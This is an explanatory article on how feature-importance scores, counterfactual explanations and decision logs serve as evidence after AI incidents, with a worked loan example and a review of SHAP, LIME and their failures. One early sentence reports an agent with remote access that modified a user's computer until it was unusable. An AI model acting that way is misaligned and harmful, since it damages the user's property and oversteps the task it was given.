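# Feature importance, counterfactual explanations and decision logs as evidence after an AI incident

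## What records can explain an AI system's decision after something goes wrong?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to a harm, the people who built or ran it can offer three main kinds of record to explain what it did. Feature-importance scores measure how much each input mattered. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the inputs that would have altered the outcome. Decision logs record what the system received and produced while it was running. The first two come from a research field known as explainable AI, while logs come from the much older practice of record-keeping in engineering and administration.

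### Predictions, decisions and incidents

A feature is an input value that a model uses, such as an applicant's income or a missed payment. The model computes a prediction from these features, such as a risk score or an estimated probability that the applicant will default. The decision is what the organisation or its software then does with the prediction. It often depends on a threshold, the score at which the decision changes.

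A correct explanation of an AI system's prediction can still explain its decision poorly, because the decision may depend on other factors too. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that refusing someone credit is not the same as predicting that they will default. A lender may accept an applicant with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high. A retailer choosing whom to send a promotion may multiply the predicted chance that a customer will buy by the predicted size of the purchase, so the customer most likely to buy may not rank first.

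An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Many agents run on language models and may have no single score or threshold to inspect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and modified the system until the computer was unusable.

Ezell and colleagues use the OECD's definition of an AI incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines it as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A car crash that injures someone clearly fits this definition, but a refused loan fits only if the refusal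 breached the applicant's rights, for instance by discriminating. Often nobody can tell whether it did until someone has explained the decision.

### Accountability

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office, superior or journalist. The actor must explain what it did and why. The forum can question the actor and judge its behaviour, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone. Under this definition, consequences must be possible, even if the forum never imposes them.

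By this definition, a company that posts its model's documentation online is transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to read the documentation and the company does not have to reply to anyone. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) makes a similar point about audits, since a forum still has to understand and apply the information they produce. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, and that a judgement ought to lead to updates to the system because the aim is better conduct in future.

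Kun sometimes writes as if the AI itself should be questioned and sanctioned. This is hard to reconcile with Bovens's definition, since a model has no money, career or reputation to lose. *Follow the Norm* (2026) notes that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, even though human-like design encourages users to treat them as accountable. The actor is therefore the lender, car maker, hospital or developer, and a log or importance score is evidence that the actor presents to a forum.

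### Explanation among other tools

A forum does not always need an explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017), written for a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, discusses explanation alongside two other tools.

A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a system will behave in a certain way. People trust encryption because of such proofs, without asking for further reasons, but few real problems can be stated formally and completely enough for a proof. Statistical evidence describes performance over many cases. It might show that an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, or that a loan system approves more men than women after controlling for other factors. Some discrimination is visible only in such totals. But statistics cannot establish blame or innocence for a particular decision,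 which is what someone asking about one crash or one loan refusal wants to know.

Explanations cost money and engineering time, so Doshi-Velez and Kortz also ask when a decision-maker owes one. They find three conditions in existing social and legal practice:

- The decision affected someone other than the decision-maker.
- Knowing whether it was wrong has some use, such as compensation or a better decision next time.
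- There is some reason to suspect an error. A lender may have refused a loan without checking the applicant's credit report, or a driverless car may have veered off an empty road.

These conditions come in degrees. The more serious the harm, the less evidence of error is needed to justify demanding an explanation, and even a minor harm can justify it if the evidence is strong. For now, the working group would hold AI systems to the legal standard that already applies to people, so that organisations cannot escape scrutiny by handing a decision to software.

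### Four questions after an incident

People usually want to know what happened, which factors made the difference, whether the outcome would have been different without some factor, and who is responsible for it. In ordinary speech, people don't separate these questions, but evidence that answers one can leave another unanswered, as an old software failure illustrates.

On 4 June 1996, 37 seconds after the launch of the first Ariane 5 rocket, a subroutine crashed while trying to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format that was too small for it. The backup failed too because it ran the same computation. The guidance software then acted on bad data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, at a direct loss of about $370 million. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) uses the case as an example of the "problem of many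 hands", in which so many people contribute to a failure that it is hard to hold any one of them to account. Investigators knew the sequence of events, the fault behind it, and that the subroutine had no purpose after lift-off. Yet the inquiry board spread responsibility across several functions, including programmers, designers, test engineers and managers, and no individual or team had to answer directly. The European Space Agency did answer as an organisation, and Kroll accepts that this changed engineering practice.

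"Who answers for it" can mean who is to blame or who must pay compensation. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* (2026) distinguishes these questions and argues that they require different information and that answering one does not settle the other. For example, Doshi-Velez and Kortz explain that under strict liability in American product liability law, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without any inquiry into how the manufacturer chose the design. An explanation is then irrelevant to who pays, but is still needed to assign blame.

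People have different questions after an incident, depending on their role. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) lists the questions for each role in a recruitment process where a municipality was considering an AI interviewing and scoring tool. A rejected candidate has reason to ask at which step they were eliminated, how the criteria affected the outcome and what would have changed it. Someone assessing an appeal asks what the decision was based on, whether the facts the candidate raises would have changed it, and whether staff followed the procedure as designed.

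Engineers mostly ask what happened and which factor made the difference, because they have a fault to repair. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) contrasts engineers, who use explanations to troubleshoot unexpected behaviour, with regulators and auditors, who need something more formal. A regulator will often also ask whether the organisation treated similar people alike. Doshi-Velez and Kortz single out a matching use of explanation, which is to find out why two similar-looking cases received different decisions.

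A court deciding who is legally responsible commonly asks about but-for causes, meaning factors without which the outcome would not have happened. The court depends on the evidence the parties can present. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) warns that a harmed person's lawyer may be unable to audit the system or interpret the raw data from an audit.

### Three kinds of record

A feature-importance score measures how much a feature contributed to one prediction (a local score) or to a model's predictions in general (a global score). In a credit example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the size of the requested loan has a score of about 2.5 percentage points, which is its share of the increase in one applicant's estimated probability of default. The best-known methods for calculating these scores are SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors,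 and LIME, which fits a simple model around the case in question. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how such a result might read in words: Mr Smith's low income was relevant to the refusal of the loan.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. For the same Mr Smith, the explanation might be that he would have received the loan if his income had been 10,000 euros higher. One decision can have several such explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a bank's software that flags a card payment made at a casino abroad. The software might have cleared the payment if it had been made in the cardholder's home country, or if it had been for a more usual kind of purchase.

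A decision log records the inputs, system version, settings, outputs and human actions behind a decision as it happens. For an agent, the log also covers the web pages and files it read, its tool calls, and its reasoning trace, which is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action.

A decision log is recorded as the system operates. Importance scores and counterfactuals are usually post-hoc explanations, computed after the decision by probing the model with altered inputs or fitting a simpler model to its behaviour. Explaining a past decision this way requires the original inputs and the same version of the model, so somebody must have kept both. Doshi-Velez and Kortz observe that a doctor who gave no reasons at the time of a diagnosis can still supply them if a patient sues, although people's later accounts of their own reasoning are often inaccurate. An AI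 system keeps no information about how it reached a decision unless its designers arranged for this in advance.

How far a record can be trusted also depends on when it was made. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank facing a customer who suspects discrimination. In the adversarial setting, the bank usually produces the explanation itself and gains nothing by helping the customer challenge the decision. It can also choose the explanation method after it knows what the dispute is about. The bank keeps the decision log too, but the log is written before anyone knows there will be a dispute, so it can't be tailored to that dispute unless someone edits it afterwards.

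Logs can also record events that no probing of a model would reveal. In the recruitment process that Brännström and colleagues assessed, outsourced human scorers sometimes stood in for the AI, and the vendor's product did not show this on screen. The municipality kept little record of its selection meetings beyond personal notes and rough scores. Because of these two gaps, many questions about the process could not be fully answered. After the assessment, the municipality began logging informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which candidates human scorers had handled.

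### An example: a declined loan

Suppose a lender computes a risk score from three features:

- A: a missed payment appears in the lender's own file.
- B: a missed payment appears in the credit bureau's file.
- C: the applicant has recently changed address.

An application scores 60 points if it has A, B or both, and C adds 15 points. The lender declines any application that scores 70 or more. An applicant with A, B and C scores 60 + 15 = 75, so the lender declines the loan.

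A short table could show the feature-importance scores for this applicant. The scores here use the game-theory rule behind SHAP, which measures each feature's contribution against a baseline input. The baseline here is an applicant with none of the three features and a score of 0.

| Feature | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| A: missed payment, lender's file | +30 |
| B: missed payment, bureau's file | +30 |
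| C: recent change of address | +15 |
| Total | 75 |

The lender could offer two counterfactual explanations, each a single sentence. One is "Without the recent change of address, we would have approved your application." The other is "If neither file had shown a missed payment, we would have approved your application."

The decision log would be an entry that the lender's software wrote as it processed the application, along these lines:

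- Time: 3 March 2026, 09:14:05
- Application: 20871
- System: risk score version 3.2, threshold 70
- Inputs: A yes (lender's file, read 09:14:02); B yes (bureau's file, read 09:14:03); C yes (application form)
- Output: score 75
- Decision: decline
- Human action: none; the system sent the refusal letter automatically at 09:15

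## How is a feature-importance score calculated?

In the table for the declined applicant, each missed-payment record gets 30 points and the change of address gets 15. Those numbers depend on the method and the baseline, so changing either can change the explanation even when the lender's model stays the same. Four common methods are permutation importance, LIME, Shapley values (usually through SHAP) and, for neural networks, integrated gradients.

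Permutation importance gives global scores and the other three methods give local ones, although averaging the size of many local scores also produces a global ranking. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, says that developers, validators and regulators care more about global explanations, while a customer asking about a credit decision wants a local one. A global ranking can put income at the top even if income had nothing to do with the decision to refuse a particular customer credit.

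Some models, such as traditional credit scorecards, need no special method. A scorecard adds a fixed number of points for each answer, so a lender can read each answer's contribution directly from the card. The online textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* describes this as an explanation with zero approximation error. The model in the loan example is slightly more complicated because A and B share the same 60 points. The methods differ mostly in how they handle that overlap.

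### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one feature becomes useless to it:

1. Run the model on past cases with known outcomes and record its error.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the cases and leave everything else alone, so that each applicant has somebody else's value for that feature.
3. Run the same model again and record the new error.
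4. Compare the two errors, as a difference or a ratio. A larger increase means that the model relies more on the feature.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) calls this quantity "model reliance" and traces a similar measure back to Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, which combine many decision trees.

Another approach is to delete the feature, train a new model without it and compare the two models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that this measures how much the training procedure, rather than the trained model, needs the feature. Suppose the lender has 1,000 past applicants, of whom 100 have a missed payment in both files and 900 have one in neither. Shuffling A moves about 90 of the missed-payment marks onto applicants with clean records. The model gives them 60 points for payments they never missed, and its predictions get worse. But if the lender deletes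 A and retrains, the new model can use B instead and predict just as well, so A appears to have no importance. Permutation is the more relevant test after an incident, because people want to know about the model that actually ran.

A feature-importance score describes only the model it was calculated for. Suppose A, a feature from a lender's own file, scores high in that lender's model. Another lender could train an equally accurate model that uses only B, a feature from the credit bureau's file. The high score for A therefore does not establish that the lender's own file predicts default better than the credit bureau's. *Variable Importance Clouds* studies sets of models whose accuracy is close to a benchmark, to see how far their reliance on each feature varies.

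### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain a single prediction from any classifier. The idea is that a complicated model may behave quite simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The method has five steps:

1. Make many variations on the case by changing or removing features. For a text, this can mean deleting words. For a photograph, it can mean replacing patches with the average of the pixels around them.
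2. Run the model on every variation.
3. Give more weight to variations that are closer to the original case.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a linear model with only a few features.
5. Read the importance scores from the simple model's coefficients.

For a borrower, the result might be that being well behind on the latest payment raised the estimated probability of default by 8 percentage points, a large bill raised it by 5, and being in their forties lowered it by 2.

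The loan example has only eight possible combinations of A, B and C, so LIME can try them all. If each changed feature halves a variation's weight, fitting a linear model with no penalty for complexity gives 20 points to A, 20 to B and 15 to C. If each changed feature instead cuts the weight to a fifth, A and B fall to 10 points each, and C, still at 15, becomes the most important feature. A and B fall because the narrower neighbourhood gives less weight to variations that remove both missed-payment records. The records make a difference only in those variations, since either record alone brings the full 60 points.

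Neither width is correct. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* lists the lack of a standard width among LIME's main weaknesses, because a very narrow neighbourhood can fit noise and a very wide one can mislead about the case in question. The simple model can also be wrong about the original case. With the halving rule, it predicts about 82 points for an applicant who scored 75.

### Shapley values

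SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Here the contributors are the features, and the total is the difference between the model's prediction and its prediction for the baseline. Researchers had already applied the rule to models before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all express a prediction as a sum of feature effects.

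To calculate the values, start from the baseline and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score rises at each switch. The order makes a difference. Whichever missed-payment record comes first brings 60 points, and the other then adds nothing. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every possible order. With the baseline A = B = C = 0, the three features have six orders:

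| Order of switching | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 15 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 15 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 15 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 15 |

The averages add up to 75, the applicant's full score. The general formula does the same calculation without listing every order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

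φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and n is the number of features. S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest are absent, which in this example means set to their baseline values. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to the output when the features in S are already present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1.

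For feature A, there are four sets to consider:

- The empty set has weight 1/3, and A adds 60 points, which contributes 20.
- The set {B} has weight 1/6, and A adds nothing.
- The set {C} has weight 1/6, and A adds 60 points, which contributes 10.
- The set {B, C} has weight 1/3, and A adds nothing.

The total is 30, as in the table.

### Choosing the baseline

A Shapley value is a share of the gap between one prediction and a baseline. The gap in the example is 75 only because the baseline applicant scores 0. Now suppose that the baseline applicant has also moved house recently, so that C = 1. That applicant scores 15, and the gap shrinks to 60:

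| Baseline | Baseline's score | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0, C = 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 75 |
| A = 0, B = 0, C = 1 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

The decision is the same, but the change of address no longer appears in the explanation because the applicant and the baseline share it. A lender that mostly serves students might reasonably use this baseline, comparing each applicant with somebody who has just moved. But being able to choose the baseline gives the lender some room to pick a convenient explanation, and a customer who sees only the final scores cannot tell whether it has done so.

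SHAP users commonly average over a set of reference cases instead of picking one baseline applicant. If half of the reference applicants had moved recently and none had missed a payment, their average score would be 7.5. A and B would still get 30 points each, and C would get 7.5.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from international insurance supervisors in which an insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. This explanation is easy to read but gives no baseline, so the customer can't know whether the comparison is with the average driver, the cheapest policy or something else. These scores also don't measure the distance to a threshold, which is one reason they can misdescribe a decision.

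### Filling in absent features

When the baseline is a set of reference cases, the method also needs a rule for choosing values for the features not in S. It can draw them from the reference cases regardless of the values of the features in S, which treats the two groups of features as independent. Or it can account for correlations by drawing only values that tend to occur alongside those of the features in S.

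The choice matters most when features carry the same information. Take the 1,000 past applicants again, with missed payments in both files or in neither, and imagine a simpler model that gives 60 points for A and ignores B completely. The average score is 6, so an applicant with both records is 54 points above it. The two rules divide those 54 points differently:

| How the method fills in absent features | A | B |
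|---|---|---|
| Independently | 54 | 0 |
| According to correlations | 27 | 27 |

Under the independent rule, B gets no credit because it cannot affect the output. The correlated rule takes into account that every applicant with B also has A, so knowing B alone raises the expected score to 60. B then gets half the credit, even though the model never uses it.

*Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* calls the independent version "true to the model" and the correlated version "true to the data". It also ties the correlated version to causal reasoning about interventions. This seems backwards, because someone who changes one input to a model by hand leaves the other inputs unchanged, as the independent version does.

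The independent rule also has a drawback: it runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as an applicant with a missed payment in one file but not the other. The model was not trained on such cases and may give odd predictions for them. The independent rule is still the right one if the dispute is about whether the lender's model used the bureau's file. The correlated rule is better for testing whether the model's predictions track something it does not use directly. That could help in a discrimination inquiry, but a high score would be a reason to look further, not proof that the model used the protected characteristic.

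Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the correlated rule and offer independence as an optional assumption that makes the calculation easier. Two analysts can therefore report "SHAP values" for this model and disagree about whether B had any importance. No one else can check a SHAP score unless the analyst records both the rule and the baseline.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients suits neural networks because software can compute their gradients efficiently. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline, which for an image is often plain black, to the actual input. At each small step, it computes the gradient for every feature. It then averages each feature's gradients and multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values. According to *Global Explanations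 of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the exact answer, and the choice of baseline remains an open research question.

The loan model has no gradients because its inputs are yes-or-no, but the smooth formula 60(A + B − AB) + 15C gives the same score as the model for every combination of inputs. Along the line from all zeros to all ones, the gradient for A is 60(1 − B), which falls steadily from 60 to 0 as B rises. Its average is 30, so A gets 30. B also gets 30 and C gets 15, and all three match their Shapley values. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the contributions add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at the baseline if the output is differentiable everywhere.

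*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, borrowed its approach from economists' work on sharing costs. It started with properties that a fair division should have and argued that integrated gradients was the only method with those properties. Other researchers then found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) have since proved that, within a restricted class of methods, integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies each of four different sets of conditions.

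*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also states that it does not address interactions between features. Shapley values have a similar limitation. They give A and B 30 points each in the lender's model, where either record is enough to add the full 60 points, but they would give the same scores in a model that adds 30 points for each record.

### The case for SHAP

Its users' main theoretical argument is that SHAP follows from a few reasonable requirements. Lundberg and Lee give three:

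- **Local accuracy:** the contributions and the baseline value add up exactly to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the case gets no credit.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds more than before, or the same amount, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that express a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy all three properties. LIME with its usual settings fails local accuracy, consistency or both, as when it predicts 82 for a score of 75. Lundberg and Lee also found a set of weights that makes LIME's fitting procedure return Shapley values. This version, which they named Kernel SHAP, works on any model.

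These advantages help when an organisation has to compare thousands of explanations. But the proof applies only after somebody has chosen how to represent an absent feature. In the loan example, both baselines satisfy the same requirements, but the address change gets a different score under each.

The number of feature sets doubles with every extra feature, so a model with 30 features has more than a billion. Kernel SHAP samples these sets instead of evaluating them all. The credit-scoring textbook suggests about 2,000 samples per explained prediction for 25 features and at least 10,000 for 100. The main practical argument for TreeSHAP, an algorithm for models made of decision trees, is that it is faster. It follows the applicant's branch at a split on a feature in the set, but at a split on an absent feature it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took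 each one. Because many feature sets share the same branches, TreeSHAP avoids repeating the work for each set, and its running time grows manageably with the size of the model. Widely used tree packages such as XGBoost and LightGBM include it.

This makes it feasible to calculate scores for every decision as it is made. The textbook advises lenders to store SHAP values alongside predictions and audit them periodically. In the loan example, a lender might see that the average contribution of address changes had doubled in a month and check whether the form or the population of applicants had changed. Stored scores also help after a complaint, because nobody can then pick a new baseline to suit the dispute.

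Lenders also use SHAP to rank their reasons for refusing credit, which American law requires them to give. According to the textbook, the scores are good enough for this if the lender chooses the reference population carefully, groups feature values into ranges a customer can understand, and documents the procedure. The textbook recommends LIME as a cross-check. If the two methods disagree about the top three features, the lender should investigate the model before sending the explanation.

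### Use in finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI used some method to explain it. General feature-importance rankings (72%) and SHAP (64%) were the most popular, and more than half of firms used at least three methods. SHAP is popular partly because tree models are common. Gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, made up 32% of all reported uses of AI, more than three times the share of any other type.

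The survey's next edition, DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), came out in October 2026 and showed a quite different mix of systems. Of the 196 responding firms, 86% used AI, and generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Singaporean regulator's observation that generative AI generally lacks established explanation methods, so the 2024 figures may overstate how much of the AI now in use comes with a SHAP explanation. Classical machine learning is still widely used, however. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts its adoption at 75%, slightly ahead of generative AI at 71%.

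Firms are also buying more of their AI from outside. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports from the same British survey that only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Kernel SHAP and LIME only require running the model many times on altered inputs, but TreeSHAP requires access to the trees themselves. A lender that has bought a finished scoring service may have to rely on the vendor for feature-importance scores and accept the vendor's choice of baseline.

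## Why can importance scores misdescribe a decision?

In the loan example, SHAP gives the least importance to the only feature that could have changed the decision by itself. It assigns 30 points to each of the two missed-payment records, A and B, and 15 to the change of address, C. Removing only A or only B leaves the applicant's score at 75, because the other record still adds the full 60 points. Removing only C cuts the score to 60, below the threshold of 70, so the lender approves the loan.

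SHAP correctly divides up the 75 points, but its calculation does not use the threshold. Importance scores also have other problems. Different methods often give conflicting results for the same prediction, there are mathematical limits on what anyone can infer from a score, and an organisation under investigation can influence the result.

### Scoring the decision instead

Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that importance scores can mislead in this way wherever a system turns a prediction into a decision. In one of their examples, a system acts on any case that scores 1 or more, and a case with features X, Y and Z scores 22. SHAP attributes 10 of those points to Z and 6 each to X and Y. Z has the highest importance score but never affects the decision, because it adds points only when X or Y is present, and either of those reaches the threshold without it.

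They accept that SHAP's developers meant it to explain predictions, so they are criticizing how people use it. An obvious fix is to run SHAP on the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. In the loan example, C triggers the refusal in four of the six possible orders, A in one and B in one. C therefore gets about 0.67, and A and B get about 0.17 each. The change of address now comes first, which is an improvement for a lender that has to rank its reasons for refusing.

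These scores still don't show what would have to change. Imagine a second lender that declines anyone who has recently moved, and also anyone with a missed payment in both files. The same applicant gets the same scores from both lenders:

| Lender declines if the applicant has | A | B | C | Changes that lead to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, together with A or B | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | Remove C, or remove both A and B |
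| C, or both A and B | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | Remove C and either A or B |

Removing the address change is enough to reverse the decision at the first lender, but at the second the applicant would also have to clear one of the missed payments. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a case where a feature scores exactly zero even though removing it would reverse the decision. The feature pushes towards the decision in some orders and away from it in others, so its effects average to zero.

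### Three case studies

Fernández-Loría and colleagues then looked for the same problems in real data, using simulated decisions. The first study used 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a platform where individuals fund each other's loans. A logistic regression, one of the simplest credit models, estimated each borrower's probability of default, and the simulated lender declined anyone above 23%. SHAP ranked loan size as the most important feature for all four declined applicants the researchers examined. Two of these applicants had the same top features, but one had six counterfactual explanations and the other had fifteen, with only one in common.

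The paper then considers only the loan amount and annual income of one applicant. Either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough for approval. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points stricter, the applicant needed both. SHAP gave each feature a score of 0.5 in both cases. Model complexity can't explain this, because the model was simple and only the threshold had changed.

The second study used the Facebook Likes of 587,745 Americans. In its example, a fictional firm used them to predict who was over 50 and sent those people an advertisement. One recipient was 34. Across five runs of SHAP's sampling procedure, only Paul McCartney's page was always among the three most important for this user's prediction. With eight times as many samples, the top three stopped changing, but each run took 21 seconds instead of 3. The instability is a fault in the approximation and is little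 evidence against Shapley values themselves, but anyone who relies on sampled scores after an incident should run the calculation more than once.

In the third study, a veterans' organisation chose which households to ask for donations. One model predicted whether a household would give, another predicted how much, and the system multiplied the two predictions. For one chosen household, the average size of past gifts had a negative importance score in the model that predicted the amount, but it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of why the system chose that household. The comparison is slightly unfair because the score describes one model and the counterfactuals describe the whole system. But an organisation that keeps only separate scores for each model would have the same problem explaining the system's decision.

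Fernández-Loría and colleagues were promoting counterfactual explanations as the alternative, and they chose examples that show the contrast clearly. The studies show that the mismatch occurs in realistic systems, but they don't show how often.

### Methods that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that explanation methods often disagree, so an investigator who runs several to gain confidence in a result may find that they conflict. They interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

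The interviewees cared little about the raw numbers, which 24 of them considered impossible to compare across methods. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these concerns. The table shows the measures for two explanations from the loan example. SHAP gives A, B and C scores of 30, 30 and 15, while LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives them 10, 10 and 15. A and B tie in both, so A is listed first.

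| Measure | What it compares | SHAP and LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that also push in the same direction | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
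| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.33 |

The first two measures look perfect only because the model has three features and all of them raise the score. The other four show that the methods give the applicant quite different explanations.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on real data. One dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on a German credit dataset, which has 20 features instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

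When LIME and Kernel SHAP both scored large patches of photographs, they agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels showed almost no correlation (0.001). Explanation methods therefore don't always contradict each other, and their disagreement depends on the kind of data and on what counts as a feature.

In a second study, 25 participants, about half of them from the first, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option. Some cited its theory, and others said it suited tabular data or matched their intuition. None of these reasons shows that an explanation is faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their daily work, 12 either used ad hoc rules to settle them or didn't know how to.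 The paper reports this as 86% of participants, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

SHAP and LIME can give different scores for the same decision without either being wrong, because they answer different questions. SHAP scores account for the gap between the model's output and a baseline, while LIME scores describe how the model behaves near one case. An investigator still has to know which question the incident raises.

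*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give similar results for them. This might reduce confusion in daily work, but it can't help with a model that has already caused harm, because retraining produces a different model. Agreement between the methods would also be weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since the developer would have trained the model to produce that agreement.

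### When scores are no better than guessing

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, and higher scores are better. The baseline applicant earns €20,000 and scores 40, and the actual applicant earns €50,000 and scores 60. Income is the only feature, so SHAP must give it +20. But the model's score might still be rising at €50,000, or it might have peaked at €45,000 and started to fall. Income gets +20 either way, so the applicant can't tell from the SHAP value whether earning more would help.

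Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, prove that this problem is very general. Their result rests on three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Completeness is what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the scores add up to the gap from the baseline. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
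- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off. Moderately sized neural networks qualify.

Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the case can occur together with any score. Now suppose someone uses only the scores to test whether a model has some behaviour, such as an output that rises with income. The test's sensitivity is its chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is its chance of ruling the behaviour out when it is absent. Both refer to the worst case across all models of that type. The theorem is:

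specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A test based on these scores that detects the behaviour 80% of the time when it is present can therefore correctly rule it out at most 20% of the time when it is absent. Guessing "present" 80% of the time without looking at the scores would do as well.

Lundberg and Lee count completeness in SHAP's favour, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its baseline output. To add up this way, the scores have to reflect how the model behaves all the way from the baseline to the case. They can therefore mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if one feature changed slightly, because that depends only on how the model behaves near the case.

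A worst-case theorem may not describe how the methods perform on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether each method's scores could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

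The methods do describe linear models correctly, and a plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. The theorem does not directly cover the loan example, whose features are all yes-or-no. Nor does it strictly cover the tree models that many lenders use, because the proof relies on slopes and these models' outputs change in flat steps. It therefore does not prove that every SHAP score in a bank is worthless, although scores for such models can still mislead, as the loan example shows.

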